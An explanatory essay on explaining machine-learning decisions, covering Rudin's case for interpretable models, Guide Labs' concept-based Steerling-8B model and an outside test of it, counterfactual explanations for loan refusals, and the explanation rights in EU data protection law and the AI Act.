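Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such gaps make explanations unsuitable for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. By an explanation, Rudin means a second, simpler model that reproduces most of what the original does. If the second model matched the original's computation completely, nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and people who cannot tell which ones cannot trust any of them, or the model they are supposed to explain.

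One reply to Rudin's argument is that a partial explanation can be entirely true. For the toy photograph, it is true that the network would have answered "bedroom" if the sofa neuron had been at zero, although that statement could not replace the network. Rudin's argument applies to explanations that make predictions for every input, and this one is about a single decision.

Suppose a lender explains its complicated model with a simple rule, and the two agree on 900 of 1,000 applicants. The lender has both answers for every applicant, so it can identify the 100 disagreements and withhold the rule from those people. The more serious problem is among the other 900, where the rule matches the model's answer but possibly for a different reason.

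Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of the program's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, so a model can imitate its scores well and still misrepresent how it calculates them. An intervention on COMPAS itself could settle whether it depends on race beyond those correlations.

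An explanation can also be true without answering the question. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps for one photograph, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Both may correctly locate the pixels that matter, but neither explains why the network classified the photograph as a dog and not a flute. The refusal letter that mentioned only the applicant's debt had the same flaw.

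The reply to Rudin therefore works only if someone has tested the given reason on the case at hand and that reason is enough for what the user wants to do. Few explanations that users see today come with evidence of either condition.

### Using a simpler model instead

Rudin prefers to use a model that people can read directly. A list of three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. The simpler model's inputs are also easier to enter correctly. If clerks make a typing error in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

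Rudin reports that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful variables, such as income or number of convictions. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different methods differed by at most 1%. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Rudin wrote this in 2018, before today's chatbots, and a model as simple as a list of three rules can't hold a conversation.

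Many of the decisions people most want to contest, such as those about loans and bail, do use structured data. Rudin's argument remains strong there, because a lender that can use a readable model has little reason to explain an unreadable one. The obstacle to using readable models may be commercial. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who says that nobody will pay for a few conditions they could apply in their head. Kayser-Bril suggests that the law could require interpretable models wherever they perform as well as black boxes.

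### A chatbot built to show its concepts

The company Guide Labs is trying to train language models to be interpretable. It released its model Steerling-8B in February 2026 and, in June, opened a chat platform called Clarity to invited users as a research preview. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) describe a panel beside the conversation that lists the concepts behind each passage of an answer, such as wildlife after a question about African animals. Users can amplify or suppress a concept and compare the new answer with the old one.

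The technical details are in a report by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. After the last ordinary layer, a concept module divides the activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. The score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of the values in h, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and one from the remainder. The model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unlabelled ones, according to Classmethod's hands-on look at it, *Can You See What's Inside?*. For any one token, the model uses at most 32 of the named concepts and 128 of the others.

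The three parts always add up exactly to h because the remainder, ε, is simply h minus the other two. Researchers could divide any network's activations this way, so "exactly" is a weaker claim than it seems. Steerling differs in its training, which often switches off ε so that the model learns to rely on the concepts.

Guide Labs' model has a remainder that lies outside its concepts, although *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a design that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". According to the technical report, Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because models trained without it were noticeably less capable. On average, the concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions in the base model and 89.3% after training on instructions. Both figures include named and unlabelled concepts.

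Even a small remainder can decide an answer. Suppose the model is choosing between two words:

| Next word | Named concepts | Unlabelled concepts | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "approve" | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| "refuse" | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 7.4 |

The concepts supply 87.5% of the score for "approve", close to the model's real average. But by themselves they give "refuse" the higher score, and the remainder changes the decision to "approve". A panel that listed only the top concepts would leave out the reason for the answer.

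The module also comes after all the layers that process the user's message, so it can show that "wildlife" made a word more likely, but not how the model got from the message to "wildlife". Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, stating that their guarantees cover specific questions about inputs and concepts, not every neuron.

The names can be incomplete too. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The panel would calculate the concept's effect correctly but describe it wrongly. The unlabelled concepts need names after training, like the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding some with a clear meaning, including one for British spelling and one for "you" in six languages.

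A second panel shows passages from the training data. Guide Labs' launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents these as the data that "drove the output". According to the technical report, the system only retrieves similar passages and does not estimate whether they influenced the answer.

### What an outside test found

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether people could use Steerling's concepts to correct its mistakes. The model read descriptions of patients and had to recognise those in danger. It missed 85 of the 132 dangerous cases that a physician had written. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of danger.

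| Concepts set to zero | Missed dangers corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the danger | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Chosen at random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones, so the changes probably disturbed the model in a general way instead of correcting its reasoning. A doctor who saw a missing concept in the panel and tried to fix it could have made the results worse.

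A model that uses at most 32 of 33,732 named concepts for each token will have about 99.9% of them near zero by design, and the few active ones could still matter a great deal. Basu and colleagues' finding that 99.92% of concept values are close to zero therefore does not show that the concepts have little influence, as they suggest. They also ran their test before Clarity opened and overwrote concept values directly, whereas the method in the company's technical report adds a concept's direction in earlier layers. Their result may therefore not apply to the platform's steering button.

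The company's own tests of that method gave mixed results. In a late version from the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Further training improved steering, raising the combined score for expressing a concept and writing well from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, about what the earlier version scored when researchers asked for the concept in the prompt.

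In an example from Plant and Guo, a chatbot asked to describe a computer scientist described a man. When they suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral, and they conclude that one can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. But the change in wording does not show that the chatbot would judge a woman's application fairly. To test that, they would have to compare its decisions on applications that differ only in the applicant's gender.

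Interpretability has so far reduced performance, although Guide Labs' experiments suggest that the reduction does not grow with scale. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, above Llama 2 7B (27.9%) but below Llama 3 8B (55.4%), which used much more computing power. These models are all small by current standards, and the experiments stopped at 8 billion parameters.

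### What would have changed the decision?

A person refused a loan may care less about the model's computation than about what to do next. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome, such as "if your income had been higher, the loan would have been approved". The lender finds one by changing details of the application and rerunning the model until the decision changes, which requires no access to activations.

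Suppose a lender approves loans when income minus debt is at least 30, in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 34 and a debt of 10 scores 24, so the lender refuses. With the other figure unchanged, an income of 40 or a debt of 4 would have been enough. Each of these explanations is true, and the applicant can check them by applying again.

The advice may fail if the lender changes its model in the meantime. Madsen and colleagues cite research showing that advice based on one model can be wrong for another that performs equally well. Suppose the replacement counts debt twice and requires a score of 24:

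| Applicant | Current model | Replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| Income 34, debt 10 | 24, refused | 14, refused |
| Income 40, debt 10 | 30, approved | 20, refused |
| Income 34, debt 4 | 30, approved | 26, approved |

An applicant who spent a year increasing their income would be refused again. A lender could prevent this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would help the applicant more than a fuller explanation of the old model.

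Counterfactuals also leave things out. "Had you been ten years younger" may be true, but nobody can act on it. If the lender chooses which change to mention, it can describe the effect of income and omit a postcode that would have made the same difference. A counterfactual that changes the decision proves that the model used the data it alters, but doesn't show whether it used any other data.

### What European law requires

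An Austrian customer who could not get a phone contract asked Dun & Bradstreet how it arrived at its credit assessment. In its judgment of February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Paragraph 66, as quoted by datenschutz notizen, entitles the person to an explanation in "a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". A company therefore cannot meet this duty by handing over its algorithm, and a list of 204,800 activations would not meet it either.

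The court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation does not replace the duty to describe the procedure the company actually applied. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in the information.

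Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies to most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including creditworthiness checks, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, even if an employee made the final decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

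Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. Those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, so the delay may not cover the right to an explanation. But an organisation may struggle to explain a system before its supplier has to provide the documentation that the postponed rules require.

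### Where activations could help

Most of what these people need does not depend on activations. A list of the data used would let the customer notice an outdated address or someone else's unpaid bill. Changing the inputs and running the model again shows what would have led to a different result. To explain the system's role, a bank has to describe its own procedure, including whether employees can overrule the score and whether they ever do.

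Activations could help check whether the stated reasons are the ones the system applied, particularly when the system is a language model. Suppose a landlord uses one to rank written applications for a flat. The list of data doesn't include nationality, but the model may infer it from an applicant's phrasing. An investigator can rewrite the application to test the cues they think of, while a probe might detect the inference even when nobody knows which words led to it. The investigator could then remove the direction the probe found from the activations and see whether the ranking changes, though this might also disturb other information.

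Few applicants could carry out or evaluate such a test. A data protection authority or a court-appointed expert could, and might be able to examine the model without making it public. The applicant would need only the result: "The system inferred your nationality from your letter, and without that inference you would have been invited to view the flat."
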